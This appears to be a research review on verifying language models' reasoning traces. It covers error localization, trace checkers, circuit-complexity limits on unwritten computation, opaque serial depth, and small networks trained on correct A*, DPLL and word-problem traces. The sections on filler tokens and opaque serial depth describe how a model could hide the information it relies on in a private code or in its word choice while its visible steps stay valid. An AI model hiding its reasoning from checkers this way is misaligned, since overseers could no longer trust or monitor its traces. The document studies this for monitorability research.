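In 2023, language models were poor at finding mistakes even in simple traces. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, 2023) collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of task, such as sorting words alphabetically. In one trace, the model left "hypochlorite" out of the list at step 4, although its final answer had all four words in the right order. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such traces first went wrong. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the right verdict on only 52.9% of the traces.

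Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the location of the first mistake in its own traces, and the model rewrote that step and continued from there. On a task that required tracking shuffled objects, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.4% when the model restarted from a random step. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was finding mistakes, not repairing them. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still had trouble finding mistakes even when they could see a correct solution.

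The claim that language models cannot find reasoning errors no longer holds in general. In 2024, o1-mini reached an F1 of 93.2 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. Smaller models can also do better if they write their reasoning in separate steps from the start. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues tested this on eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026). They prompted each model to write one observation, calculation or deduction at a time. When the answer key showed that an answer was wrong, the model reread its numbered steps, named the first wrong one, and restarted just before it.

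The researchers counted a restart as clean if no error remained in the text before it. With numbered steps, 60–80% of restarts were clean, compared with 30–45% when the models wrote ordinary prose and had to quote the faulty passage. Clean restarts led to a correct answer two to four times as often as restarts that weren't clean.

A model could get a perfect score on this measure by always naming step 1, but the larger models' choices clustered around the reference location. The reference is itself uncertain, because the three other language models that produced it all named the same step in only 51% of the structured traces. When they disagreed, the researchers used the earliest step any of them had named, which makes the test stricter but may place some errors too early.

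These models had information that their answer was wrong. When they had to determine this themselves with a single check, the correction process spoiled 10.9% of the right answers and fixed only 6.2% of the wrong ones. The models had serious difficulty deciding whether a trace contained an error, even though they could often locate one when they had information that it was there.

Locating errors can be useful in training even when it is unreliable. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and the usual method gives every token in an attempt the same credit. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead had the model name the first wrong step in a failed attempt, return to the point before it, and write four new continuations. Differences in reward among the four could only come from what the model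 wrote after that point.

The researchers compared the restart points chosen by the model in training, OLMo-3-7B, with error labels from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. OLMo's attempts at programming problems averaged about 17 steps, and about half of its restart points were at or before the labelled error. Of these restarts, 28.7% produced at least one correct solution in four tries, compared with 16.3% of restarts after the labelled error. Some of this gap may arise because an earlier restart lets the model redo more of the problem. Still, training with self-chosen restarts reached the same pass rates two to three times as fast as training with random restarts, so the model's choices contained useful information.

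### Translating prose into a checkable language

In the translation system that *VeryTrace* describes, a language model turns each step of the prose into one of four types and lists the facts and earlier steps that it depends on. Some parts then go to a program and others to a second model, which audits them:

| Part of the translated trace | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| References to earlier steps | A program, which rejects references to missing or later steps |
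| COMPUTE, such as x = 2 * 15 | A program if it can run the expression, otherwise a model |
| ASSUME, a premise taken from the problem | A model |
| DEDUCE, a claim with its premises and a named rule | A model, which judges whether the claim follows |
| CONCLUDE, the final answer | A model, which judges whether it follows from the earlier claims |
| Conditions set by the problem | A program if they are formulas, otherwise a model |

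The share of checks the program can handle depends on the subject. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it handled 80.7% of the computation checks but only 10.8% of the checks on conditions. On a test about family relationships, it handled 2.8% and 0.8% respectively, so a "verified" trace there relies mostly on a language model's judgment.

A translation can hide an error. The faulty Euclid trace contains the false line 252 mod 105 = 63. If the translation faithfully gives the expression 252 mod 105 and the recorded result 63, the program computes 42 and rejects the step. But if the translating model records 42 instead, perhaps to correct the mistake, the step passes. A bad translation can also make the program reject a correct step. For example, the trace may correctly state that dividing 252 by 105 leaves 42, but if the translation gives the expression as 252 / 105,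 the program gets 2.4.

*VeryTrace* guards against a related problem, in which the translator leaves out a condition because the trace violates it. One model call lists the facts, assumptions and conditions using only the problem, and a second call translates the trace. However, in the second call the model is also instructed to add any further assumptions that the trace states, so an unjustified assumption could end up on the list that the audit treats as given.

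Separating the two calls had mixed results. It raised correct AIME answers from 26 to 27 out of 30 and success on a planning task from 88.4% to 94.7%, but slightly lowered accuracy on family relationships. The researchers also had a model rate the translations' faithfulness from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 when the verifier's verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong, so the ratings would do little to identify bad translations.

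On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the verifier accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. Its reported error-detection F1 of 0.899 is not comparable with ProcessBench's own F1, because it measures whether the verifier detected that a solution was faulty, not whether it found the first wrong step.

### Model judges and exact checkers

An exact checker gives the same verdict every time, and anyone can inspect its rules. A model judge can read prose that no parser could handle, but it can miss errors or report ones that are not there. One *VeryTrace* experiment compared the two by having a model do the program's checks of computations and conditions. Correct AIME answers fell from 27 to 25 out of 30. Success on planning tasks fell from 91% to 84% in medium-sized worlds and from 82% to 77% in large ones, but rose from 98% to 99% in small ones. These differences are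 modest, but most favour the program over the model.

*Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses each kind of checker where it is suitable. In its search puzzles, a model converts resources by fixed rules and must record whether each result is new or already seen. A program replayed 24,000 traces and found 5,318 first errors. In 67.7% of these, the model had applied the expected rule but confused a new result with an old one. The program could identify the kind of error because it computed the expected next entry before reading the model's.

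For difficult science and general-knowledge questions, no such program existed, so the researchers used GPT-6-Astra. It marked 3,197 errors in failed traces by two other models and proposed a correction for each. A second model, gpt-6.1-sol, reviewed a sample of 48 and confirmed 42 of the errors, along with 33 of the 42 corrections proposed for them. This suggests that most of the marked passages were wrong. But the review did not measure how often GPT-6-Astra missed an earlier error, so it doesn't show how well GPT-6-Astra finds the first one. The reviewer may also make some of the same mistakes as GPT-6-Astra.

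The same experiment limits the other half of the 2023 finding, that models can repair an error once they know where it is. Correcting one step helps little if the model can't complete the rest of the problem. Li and colleagues inserted the corrected step, which gave the original model more than the error's location, and let it continue. For errors that the model tended to repeat when asked about that step alone, Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 17.1% to 41.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only from 5.2% to 5.9% on the harder Humanity's Last Exam.

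### Labels from inserted errors

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often insert mistakes at known places in correct traces. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives another reason for inserting them. The study compared how well people find errors in different layouts, so the researchers needed control over the errors, which natural mistakes do not allow. They put one error into each of 42 traces and checked every one by hand.

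Inserted errors differ from natural ones in ways that affect the results. A model tends to make mistakes on steps that are hard for it, and those mistakes may look reasonable to a judge with similar training. An inserted error can be in a step that the model would have got right.

The steps before and after an inserted mistake can also cause problems. If someone changes the first remainder in the correct Euclid trace from 42 to 40 and leaves the next line as 105 mod 42 = 21, a checker can spot the error from the mismatch between the two lines, without doing any division. A model that had made this mistake itself would usually have continued with 40. Researchers can have a model rewrite the later steps to fit, but it may correct the error or add another. If the original trace already contained an unnoticed mistake before the changed step, the label marks the wrong step as the first error.

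ProcessBench avoids these problems because models made the errors themselves. But its solutions average only five to nine steps and come from models from 2024 or earlier, so they are a limited guide to the long traces of newer reasoning models.

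## What theory says a correct trace can prove

Anyone who checks a trace works only from the problem and the text, so if two networks produce the same text by different means, the checker must give both the same verdict. A valid trace therefore can't prove on its own that the model used it. Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, can partly address this, because a model may be unable to reach some answers unless it writes something down first.

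### Same text, same verdict

Suppose two models each write the three correct lines of Euclid's algorithm for 252 and 105. Model A computes each line from the one before and takes its answer from the last nonzero remainder. Model B recomputes everything from the question at each token, without using what it has already written. Both answer 21. Testing them on more problems wouldn't distinguish them, because they will write the same text as long as B calculates correctly.

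The two models' next-token functions agree on every string that either model would write and differ only on strings that neither would write. The earlier test of changing the first remainder to 40 would tell the models apart because it gives them one of these strings. Editing the trace can't separate two networks that have the same next-token function but compute it differently inside. Telling those networks apart requires measuring their internal activity.

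Validity and use can combine in four ways:

| | The model used the written steps | The model did not use them |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | It writes 42, 21 and 0, and takes its answer from these remainders | It writes the same lines but gets 21 directly from the question |
| Invalid trace | It writes 63 by mistake, continues from 63 and still reaches 21 | It writes the same faulty lines but gets 21 directly from the question |

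A checker can distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns. The answer distinguishes neither, because it is 21 in all four cases.

Evidence about whether the model used its trace appears in the text mostly when something has gone wrong, as in the right-triangle example. A valid trace followed by an answer that contradicts it suggests that the model either misread its steps or got the answer elsewhere. When the answer agrees with a valid trace, there is no mismatch to investigate. A correlation between valid traces and right answers is also weak evidence that the model used the trace, because easy problems tend to produce both.

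### Why writing adds power

The opposing argument starts from the transformer's design. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, at every position in the text at once. The network can therefore do a great deal of work in parallel, but the number of layers limits the length of a serial calculation, in which each step depends on the one before. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that the written token is the only route from the later layers back to the earlier ones, so a long enough serial calculation has to pass through the text.

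Theorists make this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to an output. Five classes of problem matter here, and each contains the one before it:

| Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Those that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates |
| TC⁰ | The same, with added gates that test whether most of their inputs are 1; examples are multiplication, division and sorting |
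| NC¹ | Those that circuits of two-input gates can solve if the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length |
| L | Those that a computer can solve with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length |
| P | Those that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning at most some fixed power of the input length |

For the three circuit classes, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input.

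According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses how written steps extend what a transformer can do on an input of length n. With about log n steps, it stays within L, which is thought to be only slightly larger than TC⁰. With a number of steps proportional to n, it can do anything a finite-state machine can do in one pass over the input. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, according to the summary of this result in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

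Zhiyuan Li and three co-authors reached related results in 2024 for transformers that store numbers at different precisions. According to *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026), a transformer stays within AC⁰ if each number has a fixed number of bits, and within TC⁰ if the number of bits can grow with log n. Writing up to about log n tokens does not raise either limit. With longer traces, a transformer with few layers can solve serial problems that would otherwise require layers in proportion to the length of the calculation.

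A proof in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows why very short traces don't help. Suppose the vocabulary has two symbols and the trace has ten tokens. Only 1,024 traces are possible, so a circuit can include a copy of the calculation for each one, test in parallel whether the model would have written it, and use the answer from the copy that passes. This adds just two levels of depth. In general, there are only polynomially many possible traces of about log n tokens, but exponentially many of n tokens, which is too many to try. A short valid trace may therefore record work that a network of fixed depth could have done without writing a trace.

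Longer traces let transformers solve more problems, and this part of the case for them needs no unproved assumption. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that if raising the limit from n tokens to n^1.5 added no power, then raising it again to n² wouldn't either. Repeating the argument would show that n tokens were enough for everything in P. But an ordinary computer can simulate, in some fixed polynomial time, a transformer that writes n tokens, and by the time hierarchy theorem P contains problems that take longer than that. This argument is only about the total amount of computation, which meaningless tokens also increase.

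All these results concern what a network could do with some setting of its weights. Merrill and Sabharwal note that the limits therefore apply directly to trained models, but that a proof that written steps could help doesn't show that a model will learn to use them.

### Composing permutations

Take five balls, A to E, in a row, and a long list of shuffles. Here "swap" exchanges the first two balls and "cycle" moves the first ball to the end. The task is to give the final order. The reference algorithm stores the current row and applies one shuffle at a time:

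| Shuffle | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | ABCDE |
| Swap | BACDE |
| Cycle | ACDEB |
| Swap | CADEB |
| Cycle | ADEBC |

Five balls have 120 possible orders, and five letters are enough to record any of them, however long the list of shuffles is. A transformer that writes every row has to apply only one shuffle per row.

A model that writes nothing can still avoid applying the shuffles one at a time. Any two neighbouring shuffles combine into a single rearrangement, so the network could combine all the shuffles in pairs at the same time, then pair up the results, and so on. For 1,024 shuffles, this takes 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. But each doubling of the list adds a round, and the network has a fixed number of layers. To handle lists of every length without writing anything, it would need a method whose depth doesn't grow with the length of the list.

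Fixed-depth methods exist for tracking two, three or four balls. With two, it is enough to check whether the number of swaps is odd. A calculation written one row after another therefore does not always require serial work. Tracking five balls is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a fixed-depth method for it would give one for every problem in that class. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) states that no transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can compose permutations of five objects at every length unless TC⁰ = NC¹.

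### The unproved assumption

The claim that this task requires written steps depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) described this as widely believed but unproved. The kind of lower bound that would settle the question shows that a specific problem is outside TC⁰. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) still listed proving such a bound as a central open problem.

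The question appears to be still open, despite several AI proofs in complexity theory that autumn. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explains in the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, which concern circuits of logic gates. *The Lagrangian Brain*, also from November, keeps the condition "unless TC⁰ = NC¹" in its theorem.

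Widely used assumptions can also turn out to be false. Since 1999, researchers had derived many hardness results from the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, a fixed-depth circuit could track the five balls and this task would no longer require a trace in theory, though a trained transformer might still never find that circuit.

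### Tokens that mean nothing

Even when a model needs to write tokens, those tokens may not need to mean anything. Pfau and colleagues, in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), trained transformers to produce a row of dots before answering. On certain tasks these models reached perfect accuracy, while models that answered immediately did poorly. The dots contain no information, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute, and later positions can use the internal results. For example, a network could check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero by testing different combinations at different positions.

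Filler tokens add only parallel computation. Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer stays within TC⁰ even with a polynomial number of them, so they would not be enough to solve the five-ball problem if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

Filler tokens can help large models too. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V3 was more accurate with filler on tasks such as adding a number to a recalled fact, though early tests on commercial models found no benefit. The gain grew with the amount of filler, then levelled off and declined.

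A valid Euclid trace could in principle work in the same way, with the model ignoring the numbers and using only the extra positions. The model's accuracy would then fall if someone deleted the trace, but not if someone changed the remainders. Removing the trace alone therefore can't show whether the model reads its own steps.

Tokens can also carry information other than what they appear to state. A model could track the balls in a private code, writing B for A, C for B and so on. The checker would reject every row, even though the model relied on those rows and answered correctly. In prose, a model could keep the visible steps valid and hide the information it needs in its choice of words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that transformers can in principle hide information this way without being detected. Researchers have examined a related possibility by training models on traces that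 don't match their problems.

Under narrow conditions, theory can show that a model used what it wrote. Suppose that the format permits only one correct text, as in the table of rows, that the list is too long for the network to compose without writing intermediate results, and that the model reliably writes the correct rows. If the model ignored the content of the rows, they would help it no more than dots would, and it couldn't produce the later ones. It must therefore have used some of the earlier rows, and the fixed format leaves no room for a private code. But it needn't have used every row, since it could compute row 40 from row 36 and the four shuffles in between, without reading rows 37 to 39.

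### How much serial work can go unwritten

That conclusion requires knowing when a list is too long for a particular network. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a measure called opaque serial depth. They treat everything the model does, including its repeated passes, as one large circuit, and mark the points that a person can read, such as the written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between marked points that passes through no other marked point, measured in the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function. The size limit rules out giant tables of stored answers, which would otherwise count as shallow circuits for almost any function.

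Each gate handles at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two levels. A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output shows how the count works:

- The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a simple nonlinear function, for a depth of 2.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 3.

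The total is 9. Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real model is impractical, so the researchers calculated upper bounds on depth for Google's Gemma 3 family. At the longest input each model accepts, the bounds range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Input length has little effect on the bound. For the smallest model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the input adds only 8.

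These bounds are far too loose to show that Gemma would need a trace for the five balls. A list of 131,072 shuffles takes only 17 rounds of pairing, and even at dozens of operations per round the total would be well below 4,490. The theorem about permutations concerns lists of unlimited length. At realistic lengths, a network may have enough depth to solve the task without writing a trace, if it learns the shortcut in training. The bounds are more useful for tasks that have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning when the outcomes of actions are uncertain, which low-depth circuits can't solve under widely believed conjectures.

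The need to write also depends on the architecture. With L layers, T tokens, activations of D numbers and K hidden reasoning steps, opaque serial depth is at most proportional to:

| Architecture | Upper bound on growth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes an internal state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that feeds its internal state back instead of writing tokens | L K (log T + log D) |
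| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No bound in these quantities |

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes a similar result for looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. These models can do any deterministic calculation that written steps allow, in the same number of rounds, without writing the steps down.

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, for example, produces text by revising a whole block of tokens over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if the information passed between rounds is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if it is readable.

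To reduce the need for such judgements, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) gives a stricter rule. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable output there, and developers have neither added outputs without such a meaning nor changed the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data. Anyone who knows the design and the training plan can apply this rule before training begins. By this measure, depth has grown slowly across open-weight models, mostly in line with the number of layers. The paper also cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the computation depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The limit on unwritten serial work has therefore changed much less than the models' abilities, although newer models may use their depth better.

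A low opaque serial depth doesn't guarantee that people can understand the trace, because under the stricter rule tokens count as readable even if later training has made the trace illegible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that a readable point shows only part of the state at one moment. A correct row of balls shows how far the calculation had got, but several methods could have produced it.

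## Models trained on correct traces

Researchers test whether a model can learn to carry out an algorithm in writing by training small models from scratch on traces written by an ordinary program. A large commercial model has learned from text that outsiders can't inspect, so a wrong step in its trace may be copied from a mistake in that text. If a small model has seen only correct traces, it has no wrong steps to copy, so any error that a sound checker finds in its trace was made by the model itself.

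### Searching mazes

Stechly and colleagues trained two networks of about 380 million parameters on correct A* traces. The networks used the design of the language model Qwen2.5 but started from random weights and had a vocabulary of only 944 tokens. Each trained on 500,000 mazes with their correct traces and paths. One network's mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, so only one direct route connects any two cells. The other's mazes were made by turning 30–50% of the cells into walls at random, which can leave loops. This way of making mazes comes from *Beyond A** (2024), by Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, which introduced the planning model Searchformer.

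The researchers tested both networks on 1,000 mazes from each of five generators. A path counted as correct if it reached the goal without crossing a wall, even if it was not the shortest.

| Test mazes | Wilson-trained: correct paths | Wilson-trained: valid traces among correct paths | Searchformer-style: correct paths | Searchformer-style: valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
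| Wilson (no loops) | 79.9% | 97.7% | 40.8% | 89.0% |
| Kruskal (no loops, many short dead ends) | 83.2% | 97.2% | 44.6% | 93.0% |
| Depth-first (no loops, long corridors) | 54.0% | 92.0% | 19.9% | 85.4% |
| Drunkard's walk (open caves with loops) | 0.0% | – | 62.1% | 85.2% |
| Searchformer-style (random walls) | 0.0% | – | 56.2% | 81.1% |

Training on traces helped, since a network trained on the same Wilson mazes without traces solved only 10.0% of them. On the kind of maze it trained on, the Wilson-trained network wrote an invalid trace for about 18 of its 799 correct paths. The Searchformer-style network did so for about 106 of 562.

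Stechly and colleagues argue that if valid traces reliably predicted correct paths, every correct path would come with a valid trace, which is a demanding standard. The results show that a correct path doesn't guarantee a valid trace, but on Wilson mazes the two still almost always occur together. Unfamiliar mazes are also not the only cause of invalid traces, because the Searchformer-style network produced its lowest share of valid traces on the kind of maze it was trained on. This may be because a maze with loops has several correct paths, so a faulty search has more ways to end in one.

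Validity also seems to vary between training runs. When the researchers repeated the Searchformer-style training from different random weights, the network solved 64.9% of mazes of the kind it was trained on, with a reported validity of 58.9%. The paper labels validity as a share of correct paths, but it is just below the path accuracy on all five test sets, which suggests that it is a share of all mazes. If so, about 91% of the correct paths had valid traces, compared with 81.1% in the original run.

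In 8.2% of the Wilson-trained network's outputs across the five test sets, the search was legal and reached the goal, but the network then answered with a different path from the one it had found. Almost all of these answers must have been wrong, because three of the test sets have only one direct route per maze and the network solved no mazes in the other two. A program that read the route off the trace would have solved these mazes.

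### Longer searches

A network that has learned A* itself should also be able to run it for longer than it did in training. Stechly and colleagues tested this with a separate network trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens.

| Length of the correct A* trace | Test mazes | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% |
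| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 1,000 | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 500 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

In the hardest group the network found only 81 correct paths, and about 42 of them had valid traces. A longer trace gives the network more chances to make an error, but this explains only part of the fall. If traces in the familiar range averaged 2,250 tokens and the risk of an error per token had stayed the same, about 78% of the correct paths in the hardest group would still have had valid traces. The network therefore became less reliable at each step once it had to write longer traces than it had in training.

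Stechly and colleagues conclude that trace length is "largely agnostic" to the difficulty of the problem, although some researchers read a long trace as a sign that a model is working harder on a harder problem. Stechly's team compared the length of each network's trace with the length of the A* trace for the same maze. Across all the test mazes, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was 0.008 for the Wilson-trained network and 0.197 for the Searchformer-style one. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, was 0.413 and 0.509, respectively.

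The separate results for each kind of maze suggest a narrower conclusion, that trace length followed difficulty while the network was executing the algorithm and stopped doing so when execution broke down. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson-trained network's Spearman correlation was 0.98, so harder mazes almost always got longer traces. A network that follows A* should show this pattern, since a valid run is about as long as the reference run. On Searchformer-style mazes, none of which the network solved, the correlation was 0.02. Both networks often kept writing until they reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, and a few such traces can badly distort a Pearson correlation.

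*Performative Thinking?* (2025), a companion study, tested a network trained on Wilson mazes on 100 grids without a maze, where the start and goal lay in open space. These are about the easiest problems for A*, yet the network solved only five and often wrote until it reached its output limit. A very long trace can therefore mean that a problem is unfamiliar, even when it is easy.

### When networks reproduce A* exactly

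Lehnert and colleagues had earlier obtained a more favourable result using a version of A* with fixed rules for breaking ties. Each maze therefore had exactly one correct trace, and the network's output had to match it. Their networks wrote the trace and the path without any wrong tokens for more than 90% of the test mazes, although the sequences were thousands of tokens long. So a transformer can learn to imitate A* very closely on mazes like those it was trained on.

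Lehnert and colleagues trained a second set of networks on traces from a version of A* that broke ties at random, so each maze had many correct traces. They scored only the paths, counting a maze as solved if any of 64 attempts contained a shortest path, and did not measure whether the traces were valid. Stechly and colleagues later ran their own checker on maze networks from that project, with 15 to 175 million parameters. At every size, they found a significant number of correct paths with invalid traces.

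Searchformer differs because its developers wanted it to depart from A*. Lehnert and colleagues started with a network that imitated A* on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked places. The network wrote 32 attempts for each training puzzle, and the researchers kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan if it was also shorter than the original trace. They then trained the network on these shorter traces. After three rounds of this, it solved 93.7% of the test puzzles optimally, with traces 26.8% shorter than those of A*. A checker for A* could reject such a trace, but that would not show that the training had failed.

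A larger model already trained on ordinary language can do better than the small networks. Stechly and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* operations written as English sentences. It solved at least 99.3% of each of the three kinds of loop-free maze, and every correct path came with a valid trace. It solved 53.4% of the caves, and only 33.7% of those correct paths had valid traces.

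Yet the same model, trained only on mazes and their paths, solved 99.7% of the Wilson mazes without writing a trace. The perfect traces on these mazes are therefore weak evidence that the written search produced the answers. Stechly and colleagues suspect that the model's original training may have included maze problems, which could explain how it solved them without a trace.

### Solving logic puzzles

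In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) checked complete traces for a logic problem. Stechly and colleagues nevertheless describe their later study as the first to rigorously evaluate trace correctness in transformers that generate text token by token. The logic problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition in a list, with conditions such as "A or not B or C". The reference algorithm is DPLL, a standard procedure that assumes a value for one variable, deduces every value that this forces, and goes back to change an assumption if a condition fails.

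Pan and colleagues trained networks of 70 and 160 million parameters on training sets of 500,000 formulas each. Their checker let the model choose the order of its assumptions and deductions but required every token to obey the rules of DPLL. They generated formulas in three ways, trained each network on one kind and tested it on all three. When the test formulas had as many variables as those in training, the networks gave the right yes-or-no answer 99.1–100% of the time and produced a completely correct trace 86.1–99.4% of the time.

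The widest gap came from a network trained on formulas favouring certain variables. The researchers tested it on pairs of formulas that differed in a single term, one with a solution and one without. It answered 99.8% correctly, but only 86.1% of its traces passed, so it reached the right answer through an invalid trace on at least 13.7% of the problems. A faulty search can easily end in the right answer because there are only two possible answers.

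As in the maze study, performance fell sharply on larger problems, here those with more variables than in training. Pan and colleagues then worked out by hand how a seven-layer transformer could carry out the procedure, and wrote a tool that turned this description into network weights. The resulting model solved every test formula with up to 20 variables. This showed that the transformer design can handle problems of these sizes, even though training on correct traces did not produce the weights needed to solve them.

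### Word problems with more steps

Puduppully and colleagues ran a similar test on the iGSM word problems. They trained a network of 124 million parameters on correct traces for problems that needed up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each of several levels.

| Operations needed | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
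| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 21 | 3,185 | 397 | 12.5% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 | 21.4% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Of all the traces for 15-operation problems, including those with wrong answers, 98.8% were valid. At 23 operations, only 42% were. If the risk of an error per operation had stayed the same, about 98% would have been valid, so the extra steps alone can't account for the drop.

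At 23 operations, 384 of the 750 invalid traces (51.2%) would look sound to someone who read only the trace, because finding the error requires comparing the trace with the problem. Most of the other 366 do not parse.

Many of these errors did not change the answer. In one trace, the model wrote a capital U where it had defined a lowercase u, but every quantity in the problem was zero. In another, it miscounted the animals in a national park as 15 instead of 6. A second park had 5 more zebra paddocks than this count, and the correct answer was 9 times the difference between the two numbers. That difference is 5 whatever the count, so the model's answer was still right. An overseer checking whether every line is true should reject both traces, but neither shows that the model lacked a method for solving the problem.

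Scoring complete traces also produces lower scores than scoring individual steps. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes a network that learned from A* traces to solve puzzles in which arithmetic must produce a target number. The network's arithmetic operations were legal 96.4% of the time. If errors were independent, a trace of 20 operations would have less than an even chance of containing no illegal ones. The network reached the target in only 71.1% of cases, since a search can miss the target even when every operation is legal.

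The treatment of abandoned attempts also affects the score. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and scores the trace separately from the final proof. One trace failed because of an invalid step in a branch it later abandoned, although the final proof was valid. The study also found many correct final verdicts without a correct trace, so harmless errors in abandoned branches do not explain every mismatch between trace and verdict.

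On iGSM, validity still predicted correct answers on the hardest problems. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces ended in the right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. Most of the valid traces with wrong answers probably passed because the checker doesn't test how a step combines its quantities. At 20 operations, this gap accounted for 124 of the 132 such traces.

Puduppully and colleagues trained the network again and found the same broad pattern. The second run answered 47.3% of the 23-operation problems correctly, compared with 58.0% in the first, but in both runs 68% of the correct answers had valid traces. Doubling the training length raised that share to only 71%.

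### Do short solutions show planning?

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), who created iGSM, drew a much more positive conclusion from it. They argue in *Physics of Language Models* that their networks learned to reason and plan ahead. Problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution patterns, too many for a small network to memorise. A network trained on problems with up to 15 operations also solved 76.8% of those with 23.

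Ye and colleagues counted a solution only if its trace was valid too, so this figure means that at most 23.2% of their network's right answers could have had invalid traces, even if all its other answers had been right. The 31.6% that Puduppully and colleagues found can't apply to this network. Puduppully and colleagues used the same recipe, but their network gave a right answer with a valid trace on only 39.7% of the 23-operation problems. How often right answers have invalid traces depends on how well a particular network has learned the task.

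The main evidence for planning is that the networks almost never computed quantities that the question didn't require, such as the walruses in the manatee problem. Ye and colleagues reason that a network can only skip these if it works out which quantities it needs before it starts writing.

The researchers looked for this information with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activations. Just before the first written step, a probe could predict whether a given quantity was needed, with 99.8% accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on problems with 23. Other probes could predict which quantities depended on which, even before the model had read the question. They probed for six kinds of information, and the probes did much better on trained models than on untrained ones.

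Puduppully and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the short solutions: the training traces never contained an unneeded step. They trained new networks on traces that were correct but computed every quantity in the problem. The 15-operation problems contained an average of 2.66 unneeded quantities, and the new network computed 2.45 of them, so whether a network writes short solutions depends on its training traces.

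In a mixed training set, 90% of the traces computed every quantity and 10% computed only the needed ones. A network that reproduced this mixture would have written minimal traces for about 44% of the 15-operation problems, counting those where every quantity was needed. The trained network did so for 73.9%. This may be because it always wrote its most likely next token, which can turn a slight preference for needed quantities into a consistent one.

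The network trained on the longer traces, which computed everything, also unexpectedly did better on 23-operation problems. It answered 68.7% correctly, compared with 58.0% for the network trained on minimal traces, although it did worse at 15 operations. It had probably trained on longer calculations, so the 23-operation problems were closer to its training data.

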